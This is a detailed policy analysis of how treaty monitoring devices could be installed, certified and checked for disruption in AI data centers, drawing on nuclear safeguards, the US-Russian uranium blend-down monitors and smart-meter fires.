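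A verifier in a hurry could install all the devices early, set them to fail open and only record, and wait until after the trial period to turn on any function that can stop work. Firmware updates should follow the same order, and the two devices in a redundant pair should receive them on different days.

The host should also have the right to remove a device without asking if there is smoke, a leak or a danger to people, or if the device is holding up a job and the verifier hasn't answered within, say, 30 minutes. In the example with stuck bypasses, letting a technician run a cable around the tap after half an hour would cut the stoppage from 21 hours to less than one.

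The handle or socket for this should be outside the sealed cabinet, under a cover that breaks visibly when opened. The technician would put the removed device, still powered if possible, in a locked box for both parties to examine. The removal starts a monitoring gap, and the graded responses apply from that minute, as they would for any other gap.

Nobody can unplug a licence check inside a chip, so a site could instead keep a reserve of licences in a sealed safe. This would work with Petrie's firmware design, where each licence is issued for a specific chip and can be stored until needed, but not with his security blocks, which accept only a response to a fresh random number and so cannot use licences made in advance. With a one-week reserve, the verifier would need up to a week longer to stop the chips, though inspectors could tell from the seal whether the host had opened the safe.

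## How have arms inspectors put instruments into working plants?

Arms inspectors have usually fitted instruments to the outside of pipes and containers, with the host's consent and after the host's regulators approved the equipment. The closest precedent for a monitored data center is the American instruments installed at Russian uranium plants. The engineers who installed the first set reported no effect on production, but getting permission took two years.

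### The duty not to disturb the plant

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its model for agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), requires the agency to avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the operation of facilities. "Undue" allows some interference, so the more specific clauses matter more.

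Under those clauses, inspectors may not hamper or delay the construction, commissioning or operation of a plant, or affect its safety. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff to carry out an operation, so if they need a valve opened, they have to ask. They also have to follow the site's health and safety procedures. The agency may install its own instruments and seals only where the state has agreed to them in a detailed annex.

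Under the model agreement, a state that plans to send nuclear material abroad has to notify the agency, which may want to measure and seal the material first. If inspectors are late, the state doesn't have to delay the shipment. The same applies to unpacking material that arrives from abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans inspectors from operating the facilities they visit. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by Acts Online, requires them to follow the site's safety rules, including those that protect "controlled environments within a facility". In a data hall, these could include rules on dust.

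An older set of rules, reprinted in IAEA (2026), bars the agency from asking a state to stop a principal nuclear facility unless the agency's Board of member governments explicitly decides to. Inspectors under those rules couldn't request a stoppage on their own authority, whereas a fail-closed tap or an expired chip licence would stop work automatically. An AI agreement that copied this clause would have to leave out most fail-closed devices, or have a similar board approve each use.

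The IAEA model also caps routine inspections of a reactor at one-sixth of an inspector-year each year, or 50 days of up to eight hours. Keeping four inspectors on duty around the clock to attend server repairs, as in the earlier example, would take about 4,400 such days a year, almost 90 times the cap. A verifier with similar limits would have to rely on instruments, cameras and sealed spares for most of its evidence.

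### Measuring uranium gas through the wall of a pipe

In 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons over 20 years. Russian plants diluted the uranium to the low enrichment that power stations use, then shipped it. The American government wanted evidence that the diluted uranium came from weapons-grade material, so two of its laboratories, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, built the Blend-Down Monitoring System.

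The system monitors the T-shaped junction where weapons-grade uranium is diluted. One pipe brings in gas in which about 90% of the uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235, a second brings in gas at about 1.5%, and a third carries away the mixture at about 4%. The weapons-grade gas supplies only about 3% of the uranium in the mixture.

*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) describes how the system measures the flow without opening the pipe. A sleeve around each pipe holds a small amount of californium, which emits neutrons. Some neutrons pass through the pipe wall and split uranium-235 atoms in the gas. The fragments travel with the gas and give off gamma rays as they decay. A shutter blocks the neutrons for 10 seconds out of every 20, so the fragments move down the pipe in pulses that detectors farther along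 can pick up.

The delay between the shutter and the detectors gives the speed of the gas. If the detectors are 3 meters downstream and a pulse takes 6 seconds to reach them, the gas is moving at 0.5 meters per second. The strength of the pulse shows how much uranium-235 is in each meter of pipe. At 0.1 grams per meter, the flow is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 grams per second.

The system also checks that the weapons-grade gas reaches the junction. The shutter on that pipe operates for 10 minutes and then stays closed for 10, and detectors on the outgoing pipe check for the same 20-minute cycle. If they detect it, the gas has gone through the junction and not down another pipe.

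*Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) gives an uncertainty of 25% for the measured flow of uranium-235, while a clamp-on power meter can be accurate to 1%. The lower accuracy was acceptable because the main question was whether weapons-grade uranium was being diluted at all. A data center verifier with a similarly simple question, such as whether a hall is running or idle, could also choose a crude instrument that is easy to fit.

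An instrument outside the pipe can still burden the plant. On each pipe, the neutron assembly weighs 740 kilograms and the detector assembly 194, so the three pipes at a junction carry about 2.8 tonnes of equipment. The pipes at the Zelenogorsk plant, the second to receive the system, are only 11 centimeters across and support that weight directly. An enclosure limits access to the area because of the radiation. The engineers also recommended a gas pressure of 50 to 60 torr, about 7% of atmospheric pressure, at the monitored points, which could restrict how an operator later runs the line.

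### Two years of approvals for three weeks of work

The promise not to cut into the pipes made approval harder. In *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement*, Mastal, Benton and Glaser (1999) explain that a system outside the pipes had to use radioactive sources, which several Russian regulators had to approve. Data center monitors could involve similar trade-offs. For example, installing a monitor on a live circuit avoids a power cut but needs stricter safety approval than working on a dead one.

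Mastal, Powell and colleagues (2000), in *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities*, describe the approvals for the first plant, in Novouralsk. The two governments agreed that the equipment would meet all Russian regulations, that the United States would pay for certification, and that a separate agreement would cover the plant's costs. Russia's nuclear regulator then issued a new rule for foreign equipment, which required a review of safety and operations, and an independent review of that review.

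| Date | Step at Novouralsk |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The two governments agree on the monitoring system |
| June 1997 | The regulator issues its rule on foreign equipment |
| May 1998 | Russia's atomic energy ministry and the plant approve a list of requirements |
| Late 1998 | They approve an assessment against that list, an outside institute reviews it, and the regulator gives final approval |
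| January 11, 1999 | Installation begins |
| February 2, 1999 | A joint committee accepts the system |

Even this system required a change to the plant's pipework, and that change needed its own certificate. Uckan and colleagues call the changes at Novouralsk minor.

The American side saved some time by running the system at home first. Engineers installed it at a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, on a loop of pipe that simulated a Russian blending line, according to *Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration*. Russian officials and plant staff came to see it, and some practiced the installation. (The two papers led by Mastal date the visit a year apart, in 1997 and 1998.) Because of the safety approvals from Paducah, the Russian side agreed to skip acceptance tests that its regulations would normally have required. A government that wanted to put taps in a foreign data center could run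 them in one of its own first. It would find faults there before the taps reached the host's data center, and the host would have more reason to trust the results.

Installation and acceptance at Novouralsk took 22 days. The joint committee, which included the ministry, the plant, the regulator and American experts, inspected the equipment before allowing anyone to load the radioactive sources or start the gas, so the monitored pipes were apparently not in use during the first part of the work. Engineers at Zelenogorsk took background readings on emptied pipes. Novouralsk had a main and a reserve blending line, and an operator with two lines can keep one running while engineers work on the other. Data center operators do the same with duplicated power feeds.

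At the end, the committee reviewed the plant's operating data and concluded that the system had not affected operations. Mastal and his co-authors include people who worked on the system, but the committee's finding is still somewhat credible because the plant and its regulator had reason to object to any disruption.

Later installations were not much faster. Uckan and colleagues report that the equipment for Zelenogorsk left Oak Ridge in 32 crates in December 2001. The Russian ministry took 30 days to inspect it for security, and Russian staff trained on it in Tennessee. The system went into service in February 2003, 14 months after it shipped.

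The uranium trade went ahead in the meantime. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that about a third of the uranium delivered through 1998 had been shipped before monitoring began at the plants that processed it. American officials had accepted this to get the material out of Russia quickly. Russia received a $100 million advance on future deliveries for agreeing to stronger monitoring, including this system. An AI agreement could similarly begin with declarations and visits while regulators review the devices, although the verifier would know less until then.

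### Interference, upkeep and repairs

The most clearly documented fault affected the monitors. *Commissioning Measurements and Experience* reports that the flow monitors on the main and reserve lines at Novouralsk worked separately but failed when engineers ran both during calibration. The two systems' shutters have to move in step because each source adds to the background radiation that nearby detectors measure. Strong electromagnetic interference in the plant put a false signal on the cable between the two control cabinets, which put the shutters out of sync.

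The engineers reproduced the failure at Oak Ridge and fixed it with hardware and software changes in June 1999, four months after the committee had accepted the system. A broken shutter on the outside of a pipe doesn't block the gas inside, so with this kind of fault the verifier loses data but the host is barely affected. A similar timing error in an active tap could take down a network link.

The demonstration in Kentucky did not prevent this fault. Data halls also contain strong sources of interference, such as the power converters in UPS units and server racks, so engineers should test monitoring devices in the actual hall, with all the devices running at once.

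Sources differ on when the system started working. Uckan and colleagues date its operation from February 1999, while GAO wrote in September that it had not yet gone into routine operation. A data center agreement could avoid this confusion by defining when monitoring officially begins, since any monitoring gap would be measured from that date.

Californium loses half its strength in about 2.65 years, so engineers had to replace the sources roughly every two years, when about 59% of their strength remained. The pipes at Zelenogorsk run about 1.25 meters above the floor, which made the equipment easier to reach. A verifier could design for easy access at little cost, for instance by putting taps at the end of a row rather than above a rack.

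The Russian side did much of the hands-on work. American monitors were not certified to work in Russian plants, so Russian technicians operated the portable instruments while the Americans watched. The same arrangement would suit a data center, because the host's electricians already know the panels and the verifier mostly needs to see that they connect the right wires.

Distance would matter more for repairs. At Novouralsk, two to four American monitors worked from a permanent office and could visit the plant daily. The other plants allowed up to six visits a year, each with 30 working days' notice. If the visits were evenly spaced, a device that failed at a random time would wait a month on average for the next visit. That wait is tolerable for a detector strapped to a pipe, but not for a device that a training job depends on.

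### Instruments that run without an inspector

The IAEA also uses instruments that work unattended between visits. It installed one, the online enrichment monitor, at Iran's Natanz plant in January 2016, and Iran had it removed in June 2022. A detector on the outside of a pipe counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits naturally, and readings of the gas's pressure and temperature show how much uranium is present. Comparing the two gives the enrichment. The monitor needs no neutron source, so it avoids the licensing and replacement work that the American system requires, but it doesn't measure the flow.

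Unattended instruments commonly have backup batteries so that they keep recording if the plant loses power. Each instrument should also have its own fuse, as a power meter's voltage tap does, to protect the plant from faults in the instrument. In a data center, the simplest arrangement would be to power monitoring devices from an office or lighting circuit with battery backup rather than from the server feeds.

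Planned shutdowns are a good time to service instruments. Most power reactors shut down every year or two to refuel, and inspectors can then check the fuel and replace seals. Under the IAEA model, the state must also report its planned operations, particularly when it will take inventory, and inspectors must take that schedule into account when they make unannounced inspections. Data centers can have maintenance stops more often. Meta interrupted its Llama 3 training run for maintenance about once a day, although those stops were short and didn't necessarily cut power to the panels.

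If a seal breaks or a camera fails, the plant can keep running, but the inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is and how much there is. Under the model agreement, a state has to report promptly if a container or enclosure has unexpectedly changed in a way that would let someone remove material. The agency can ask for an explanation and then discuss a special inspection with the state. If the agency still can't verify that nothing was diverted, its Board may take further action, but it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance.

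This supports the case for fail-open devices, with one serious caveat. After a monitoring gap, inspectors can often measure the uranium again because it should still be in the plant, but a chip's past calculations are gone unless someone recorded them. A data center verifier therefore can't rely on remeasurement to the same extent and has more reason to want a second device. The IAEA often uses two independent measures, such as a seal and a camera, for nuclear material that is hard to reach, so that one failure doesn't break the record.

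### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

Even a monitoring machine that works perfectly can hold up a plant. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors watch the exit of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile inside its canister.

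In March 1990, the American and Soviet governments were still arguing over how the inspectors would operate the X-ray equipment. The dispute held up missiles that were ready to ship until the Soviets moved several of them out without X-rays, despite American objections. The governments settled the procedures afterwards.

The IAEA rule on shipments settles the same question in advance by letting the material leave even if inspectors haven't checked it. A data center has similar checkpoints wherever inspectors examine new servers on arrival or broken ones before removal. If the host and verifier haven't agreed on what happens when the X-ray scanner is broken or an inspector disputes an image, spare servers could sit at the door while a training job waits for them. A default in favor of the host would prevent this delay by letting the uninspected server through and listing it for a later check.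 The verifier would presumably want to limit how many servers could enter this way.

### What carries over to data centers

The main practices seem to transfer well to AI data centers. A host and verifier can agree on each installation point, test the equipment in the verifier's country, let the host's technicians handle the tools, and work on one of two duplicated systems at a time. The Russian case is also evidence that a rival state will accept foreign instruments in a sensitive plant, though it took a large payment and a shared interest in the sale.

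The biggest difference between these plants and AI data centers is scale. *Installation and Operation of the Blend-Down Monitoring System* (1999) reports monitors on every pipe at each blending junction at Novouralsk, a total of six pipes across the main and reserve lines. A committee can inspect six pipes one by one. In the earlier example, measuring the current to 16,000 chips took more than 1,300 sensors, and tapping a single pod's links took thousands of splices. At that scale, regulators would have to approve a design and then check samples, so a hidden fault in the design could reach every hall. The six pipes also provide little evidence about failure rates, since even devices with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably have run on all six for a decade without a fault.

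Data centers also change much faster. The first Russian installation began 25 months after the agreement. The capacity of the largest AI data center doubles about every seven months, according to Epoch AI's figures, so it would grow about twelvefold over 25 months. A sensor clamped around a power cable or a tap at the edge of the building could outlast several generations of chips, but a device built into a server might be obsolete before it was approved. This is a strong argument for starting with cable sensors and taps, even if they give the verifier less information.

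The Russian plants' tolerance for slow procedures is weak evidence of how a data center operator would react, because a uranium plant can catch up after a stop. Russia expected about $12 billion over 20 years, or roughly $68,000 an hour across all its plants, which is close to the $85,000 an hour that 16,000 chips cost at the rental price used earlier. According to GAO, the Russian seller suspended deliveries from August 1998 through March 1999, partly over a price dispute, and delivered the last of the 1998 shipments by June 1999. The uranium was late but still valuable. A data center can't save unused chip-hours for later, and its chips lose value as better ones appear. A site with 100,000 chips would lose about $530,000 for every idle hour.

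Russia's atomic energy ministry ran the plants, negotiated the monitoring and received the advance payment, so one organization weighed the inconvenience against the money. By contrast, private companies own many of the largest AI data centers, and a government could accept monitoring on behalf of a company that gained nothing from it. The uranium agreement sets some precedent for inspecting private facilities, because it gave Russia reciprocal rights at American sites, including those of commercial fuel manufacturers. Russian officials made seven visits to these American sites from 1996 through 1998. However, visits are much less intrusive than permanent equipment, and a company would probably want its government to promise compensation before it let foreign devices onto its power and data lines.

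## Who certifies that foreign-supplied equipment is safe to install?

The country where the data center is located decides, because no international body can approve a device for every data center. In the United States, a private laboratory usually tests the equipment and a local inspector makes the final decision. In the European Union, manufacturers certify much of their own equipment, while China requires government-designated bodies to certify many products. A verifier's device would have to meet the rules of each country where it is installed, and the people checking it would often want to open it.

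### Laboratories and inspectors in the United States

American employers may use only electrical equipment that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, considers acceptable. That usually means equipment that a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" has tested and certified ("listed"). *Safety Meets Customization* (2025), a guide by the certification company SGS, describes this as a requirement for all electrical equipment at work, but the rule has exceptions, including one for custom-made equipment.

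Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), a manufacturer can use its own test data to determine that custom-made equipment is safe. But in a letter on the rule, OSHA (2013) excluded designs that a manufacturer builds repeatedly for several customers, so a meter for dozens of data centers would probably need a laboratory's approval. Even for a one-off device, the employer has to keep the test data and show it to OSHA, so the host would hold documents that the verifier might prefer to keep private.

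UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, is the best known of these laboratories and also writes standards. Its standard UL 2808, *Energy Monitoring Equipment* (2025), covers submeters and current sensors that go inside switch and breaker enclosures, on circuits of up to 1,000 volts AC or 1,500 volts DC. Sensors for 800-volt racks would fall within that range. A network tap would count as computing equipment, which has a different standard. A passive splitter uses no electricity, so the main safety question is how its cable and housing behave in a fire. OSHA's *Underwriters Laboratories Inc. (UL)* shows that the regulator recognizes a laboratory only for a stated list of standards, so a laboratory can't approve an unfamiliar device on its own judgment.

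The National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, adds rules for the installation. According to the text reproduced by Leviton, an equipment maker, monitoring equipment may go inside a breaker enclosure only if it is an accessory identified for that equipment or a listed kit for field installation. The conductors, splices and equipment together may fill no more than 75% of the wiring space at any point. In a crowded panel, adding a certified sensor could still exceed this limit, and the installer would have to put the electronics in a separate box.

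Local inspectors can reject an installation even when the meter itself is approved. According to *Application Note* (2016) from Continental Control Systems, a sensor maker, inspectors generally accepted the meter's own approval. But some asked for the conditions attached to the current transformers' approval, found that the transformers were not approved for field installation, and rejected the job. The 2017 edition of the code then required listed current transformers for this kind of work. A host that needs 1,300 sensors would want the inspector's opinion before installation begins.

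For a one-off device, a laboratory can send an engineer to do a field evaluation on site. Anyone can request one, and UL's *Questions about installed products* says UL schedules most within a few days. IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner* says equipment that passes gets a numbered label, and the engineer's report, including any limitations, goes to the inspector and whoever requested the evaluation. The inspector still decides whether to approve the equipment. This would suit a pilot with ten devices, but labeling 1,300 sensors one at a time would be slow.

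A meter's accuracy is a separate matter from its safety. NIST's *Non-Utility Electricity-Measuring Systems* (2025), a tentative American code for meters that utilities don't control, defines terms such as "event logger", a record of changes to a meter's settings. Billing rules probably wouldn't apply to a verifier's meter, since it isn't used for billing, but the host and verifier could still adopt the logger so that both could see whether anyone had changed a setting after approval.

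### Europe and China

The EU's Low Voltage Directive covers equipment between 50 and 1,000 volts AC or 75 and 1,500 volts DC. The manufacturer assesses its own product, compiles a technical file and applies the CE mark. The Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive, which is meant to stop devices from interfering with each other, works in much the same way. Neither directive requires an outside laboratory to inspect the device, but market authorities can demand the file. Equipment from outside the EU also needs an importer who takes legal responsibility for the paperwork. An agreement would have to say whether the importer is the host, the verifier or someone else.

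The Low Voltage Directive excludes electricity meters. Meters for homes, businesses and light industry fall under the Measuring Instruments Directive, which requires an independent organization, called a notified body, to examine the design and to check production or the maker's quality system. A meter on the main supply of a very large data center might not count as light industrial, in which case national rules would apply.

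China's compulsory certification system covers a catalogue of products, including many cables, breakers and computers. For many of these, a designated Chinese body tests samples and inspects the factory, even if the factory is abroad. Electricity meters also need type approval, which means the metrology authorities test a sample and approve the design. An American verifier would therefore have to give samples to laboratories that answer to the Chinese government before any device reached a Chinese data center.

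| Place | Who judges electrical safety | Who may see inside the device |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A recognized laboratory, then the local inspector | The laboratory's engineers |
| European Union | Usually the manufacturer | Authorities that demand the file; a notified body for meters |
| China | Often a designated certification body | The designated laboratory and factory inspectors |

### Test reports that cross borders

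The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, runs a scheme to avoid repeating tests in each country. A participating laboratory tests a product against an IEC standard, and certifiers in other member countries can rely on its report when they grant their own marks. The United States, China and most EU countries take part.

The scheme would probably work better for network taps than for power meters, because the safety standards for computing equipment in all three places derive from the same IEC document. By contrast, *Smart Meters for Electricity* (Colavecchio, 2019) lists requirements for accuracy, data exchange, security and radio that differ from market to market. A meter without a radio would avoid one set of approvals and fit Baker and colleagues' advice to keep monitoring devices off the internet.

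The recognition covers only the test report, so each country's certifier can still ask for extra tests, inspect the factory or refuse its mark. The tests cover shock and fire risks but not hidden functions, which a host would fear most in a rival's equipment.

### Listings, warranties, fire codes and insurers

Adding a device to a certified switchboard doesn't cancel the switchboard's certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover the addition. *Incorrect modification of certified products can defeat the equipment protection*, in the Canadian trade magazine Electrical Business, describes a certificate as a historical document. It proves that the maker built the product correctly, and it comes with conditions of use that the owner has to respect. In the United States, according to UL's *Code authority FAQs*, the local authority judges a modification and decides whether UL needs to examine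 it. Some changes need UL's evaluation in any case, and IAEI Magazine includes among them most field changes to a switchboard's busbars, the metal bars that carry its current. An electrician might have to alter these to fit a shunt or an inline meter.

Warranty terms vary, but makers commonly refuse to cover damage from modifications they didn't authorize. After a fault, the host might have to argue over whether the verifier's device caused it. The simplest solution is for the switchgear maker to offer the sensor as its own accessory, which would meet the wiring-space rule and protect the warranty. But the verifier would then have to trust a manufacturer that may be based in the host's country. For servers, it seems better to keep monitoring devices outside the case, because many hardware failures need the vendor's own repair staff.

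The National Electrical Code allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms only if the computing equipment is listed, access is limited to people needed to run and maintain it, and the room contains only electrical equipment associated with the room's operation. A strict inspector could question whether a verifier's device, or a foreign observer beside it, meets these conditions. Losing the exemption might mean rewiring the room, so the host should get the local authority's answer in writing.

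Insurers add their own requirements. FM, a large property insurer, tests products and publishes guidance on protecting data centers. A policy may also require the host to report significant changes to the building. No insurer seems to have published terms for treaty equipment, so a host would have to show its insurer the design before installation.

### What approval missed in Philadelphia and Saskatchewan

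Smart meters, which report electricity use remotely, show that equipment can meet its standards and still catch fire. UL's *Smart meter* explains that traditional utility meters had to meet only performance standards for accuracy and reliability. Utilities were responsible for their own meters, so the safety tests that other electrical equipment undergoes did not apply.

PECO, Philadelphia's electricity company, tested 150 meters in controlled settings in 2011, then installed 1,800 on the premises of customers and employees. These trials covered functions, accuracy, installation and billing, according to a PECO executive's testimony that Norman attached to a complaint against the company in *Pro Se Complainant Deree J. Norman's Supplemental Brief*. PECO began installing meters in larger numbers in March 2012 and stopped on August 15, after a fire burned an unoccupied house, according to The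 Philadelphia Inquirer's *Overheating meters probed after Peco halts installation* (2012).

The number of overheated PECO smart meters rose from 15 to 26, and three of the fires had spread beyond the meter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania PUC expands review of Peco's overheating smart meter* (2012). PECO blamed existing faults in customers' equipment for seven of the 26 cases and installation problems or water for another seven, while 12 remained under investigation, Northeast Times (2012) reported. The final count was 30. The manufacturer, Sensus, denied that its meter was the cause, according to Greentech Media's *PECO halts smart meter installation after meter overheating*.

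PECO told WHYY that all 30 incidents involved the Sensus model (*PECO to replace smart meters in 100,000 homes*). This is weaker evidence against Sensus than it sounds, because Sensus made about 186,000 of the 201,000 new meters. Even if every brand had been equally likely to overheat, there would have been about a one in ten chance that all 30 incidents involved Sensus meters. PECO still replaced the Sensus meters with another maker's, which UL had tested and found safe.

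PECO's trials were too small to reliably reveal the problem. Thirty incidents among 186,000 meters is a rate of 0.016%. At that rate, a trial of 1,950 meters would have about a 73% chance of finding no overheating, even if it lasted as long as the main installation.

In Saskatchewan, the power company SaskPower had installed about 108,000 Sensus meters of a later version when eight burned between June and August 2014. Crown Investments Corporation of Saskatchewan's *Smart Meter Review* (2014), an official inquiry for the provincial government, concluded that moisture and contaminants inside the meters were a major factor in the fires. The review's engineers found no evidence that installation had caused them. Electricians or other qualified staff had fitted five of the eight meters. The province ordered all the meters removed.

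Three of the burned meters were installed in July and August 2013, while SaskPower was still running trials. They worked for 10 to 11 months, until an unusually wet June. A trial lasting weeks in dry weather could not have exposed this fault, however many meters it included.

The meter met the American accuracy standard, ANSI C12.1, but the engineers found no proof that it met either of the two UL safety standards they considered. One, UL 2735, had come out in May 2013, five months before the full rollout. SaskPower staff had also visited PECO, where one lesson available to them was to have UL test the meters independently, but they did not order the tests.

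According to the inquiry, SaskPower had recorded burned and exploded meters of many kinds for years, including 148 in 2012, and the overall rate in 2014 was no higher than usual. But by the engineers' count, Sensus meters accounted for 18 of the 37 failures in the first seven months of 2014, although only about a fifth of customers had one.

Some meters that SaskPower had returned for display faults had internal electrical arcing in the same place as the burned ones. The company was also receiving too many high-temperature alarms to investigate. A verifier's device might show similar early signs, but they would be missed if nobody were allowed to open failed devices.

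UL eventually wrote the standard UL 2735 in response to fires, meters shooting out of their sockets, and exposed live parts. Its laboratories short-circuit and disconnect components inside the meter to check that no flame or molten metal escapes. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026) summarizes the second edition, which added specific ratings for dust and water. Indoor meters must withstand dripping water, which would be a sensible requirement near liquid-cooled racks.

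UL (2019) claimed that such fires had become extremely rare since the standard appeared. UL sells the tests, so the claim isn't independent, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the standard. Still, utility meters had an exemption similar to the one treaty devices would get, so the episode is a good reason to require ordinary approval for treaty devices.

The fires are better evidence about inline meters than about clamp-on rings, because the customer's full current flowed through the meters. A clamp-on ring carries none of the servers' current, and a data hall is drier than the outside wall of a house. However, two safe parts can be unsafe together. *Temperature rise standards tests differences and performance assessment for electricity meter* (2014), a conference paper, notes that a meter and its socket operate as one system, although laboratories didn't test them together.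 NEMA's *ANSI C12.1-2014* (2014) then aligned the meter's heating test with the socket's. A verifier should likewise have its device tested inside the panel model the host uses.

### Opening a device that is meant to stay closed

A certifier needs to open the device to check whether it could cause a fire, and the host wants to open it to look for espionage or sabotage. The verifier wants it closed, because anyone who opens it could learn how to spoof it, or replace a part. For example, MIRI proposes casting the device in resin, which would prevent a laboratory from short-circuiting a single capacitor as a fault test. The manufacturer could supply some units without resin for these tests, but resin changes how heat escapes, so the laboratory would need to test finished units too.

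Certifiers also keep checking products after the first test. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023) explains that its engineers regularly visit the factories that make certified products. If a product no longer matches the description on file, the maker has to correct it, remove the mark or ask UL to accept the change temporarily, according to UL (2014). A verifier that swapped a component to make tampering harder, without telling the certifier, could lose the equipment's certification.

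Much of this conflict goes away if the device's security doesn't depend on a secret design. Engineers from both governments could develop it together and publish the drawings, keeping secret only the cryptographic key that signs each device's readings. Published drawings would help a dishonest host search for weaknesses, but a host with physical access to the devices would probably work out the design anyway. Publication would also let outside researchers look for faults before installation.

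Drawings can't prove that a delivered device matches them, so the host should open some devices at random. Suppose the verifier delivers 1,000 devices, ten of which contain a hidden function. If the host destroys 50 to examine them, it has about a 40% chance of opening at least one of the ten. If the verifier instead delivers two devices for every position and the host picks one of each pair to destroy, that chance rises to at least 99.9%. At the $160 that ZotSupply charges for a current-sensing coil, 1,000 extra coils would cost $160,000, about as much as leaving 16,000 chips idle for two hours. A complete monitoring device would cost more. The method also works only if examiners can recognize a hidden function, which is much harder inside a computer chip than on a circuit board.

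The verifier should load its keys only after the host has chosen which devices to open, so that the opened devices hold nothing secret. Both parties could then watch over the remaining devices until installation. When a device fails in service, they should open it together. Its key would be useless if the verifier had already cancelled it.

Certification may not cover later firmware updates, as in CrowdStrike's case. Designers can reduce the problem by leaving electrical protection to fuses and insulation, so that no software error can start a fire. Certifiers could then approve the electrical design once, and the two governments would separately test and sign each new version of the measuring software. An agreement would also need a fast procedure for the few fixes that might be too urgent to wait, with the full review afterwards. During its investigation, for example, PECO sent Sensus meters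 new software that made them shut down and raise an alarm if they overheated.

### How long approval takes

How long certification takes depends mostly on whether a suitable standard already exists. PECO resumed installing meters on November 19, 2012, about three months after it stopped, and after UL had tested the replacement model. This is probably near the fast end for a new model, because PECO was in a hurry and the replacement was already on the market.

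Writing a new standard takes far longer. In November 2014, Canadian groups began work on a meter safety standard based on UL 2735 (Capkun, 2014, *Help UL develop utility meter standard for Canada*). UL's *Electric Utility Meters* (2025), a joint American and Canadian edition, came out almost 11 years later. Urgency might shorten the process, but the Russian approvals for the American uranium monitors still took about two years.

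| Case | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Listed kit already on sale | Days to weeks for local permission | Rough estimate |
| One-off device with a field evaluation | A few days to schedule, perhaps weeks to finish | UL and rough estimate |
| New model under an existing standard | Three months or more | PECO's replacement meters |
| New kind of device with no standard | Two years or more | Russian approvals, UL 2735 in Canada |

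Approval also expires in practice, because standards change. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) gave makers of current transformers 14 months to pass a full new evaluation. For meters under UL 2735, Intertek will withdraw any report that the maker hasn't updated by August 25, 2027, two years after the new edition. Devices already in panels would probably remain legal, but a replacement made after the deadline might not carry the mark. A verifier that wants an unchanged design for ten years should stockpile certified spares, or else plan a joint redesign every few years.

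A treaty could settle much of this before anyone orders equipment. The parties could list acceptable standards for each type of device, name laboratories in several countries whose reports they will all accept, and set a deadline for any national objection. Each government could also appoint one office to approve treaty equipment, so that the same design doesn't need approval from a different local inspector at every site. Governments could start certifying clamp-on sensors and edge taps while they are still negotiating, since the parties would need these under almost any agreement. This would cost little and could save a year or more if the talks succeeded.

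## How could anyone tell whether the monitoring equipment caused an outage?

Investigators could often tell by checking records taken on both sides of a monitoring device and comparing parts of the data center with and without such devices. An outage after an installation is weak evidence that the device caused it, because large training runs often stop anyway.

### Stops that happen by coincidence

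If a run stops at random about once every three hours, the chance of at least one interruption in the hour after any installation is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. Over an eight-hour shift of installation work, the chance is about 93%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, cites an estimate of one failure roughly every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. At that rate, the chance of an interruption in the hour after installation is 86%.

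Timing is stronger evidence when clocks are precise. Suppose that installing a device stops the job one time in 20, always within a minute. If the host knows only that the job stopped within an hour of the installation, the chance that the installation caused it is about 16%. If the job stopped within a minute, the chance is about 90%. But across 1,300 separate sensor installations, about seven would have an interruption within a minute by coincidence. Timing is also little help with slow faults, such as those in the Saskatchewan meters that worked for 10 months before they burned.

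### Counting interruptions before and after

A host and verifier could instead count interruptions for equal periods before and after installation. If interruptions occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. Let n be the average count before installation and r the ratio of the new rate to the old one. The difference between the counts, (r − 1)n, has to stand out against a standard deviation of √(n + rn), which gives:

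n = (z_α + z_β)² × (1 + r) / (r − 1)²

Setting z_α to 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of the chosen size. For a 5% rise, r is 1.05 and n is about 6,400.

| Rise in interruptions | Interruptions needed before installation | Time needed on each side, at eight a day |
|---|---|---|
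| 3% | 17,700 | 6 years |
| 5% | 6,400 | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 1,650 | 7 months |
| 30% | 200 | 25 days |
| 100% | 24 | 3 days |

In the earlier example, 10,000 inline devices raised interruptions by 3% if they were reliable and by 30% if they failed ten times as often. The host would notice the 30% rise within a month, but would probably replace its chips before it could detect the 3% rise. Larger sites can detect a given rise sooner because they have more frequent interruptions. At a site with an interruption every 30 minutes, detecting a 5% rise would take about four and a half months on each side of the comparison.

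The formula is least reliable for large rises, where the counts are small. According to the abstract of *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Two Poisson Rates*, this kind of approximation usually comes close to the intended power but doesn't guarantee it, so a few extra days of counting would be sensible.

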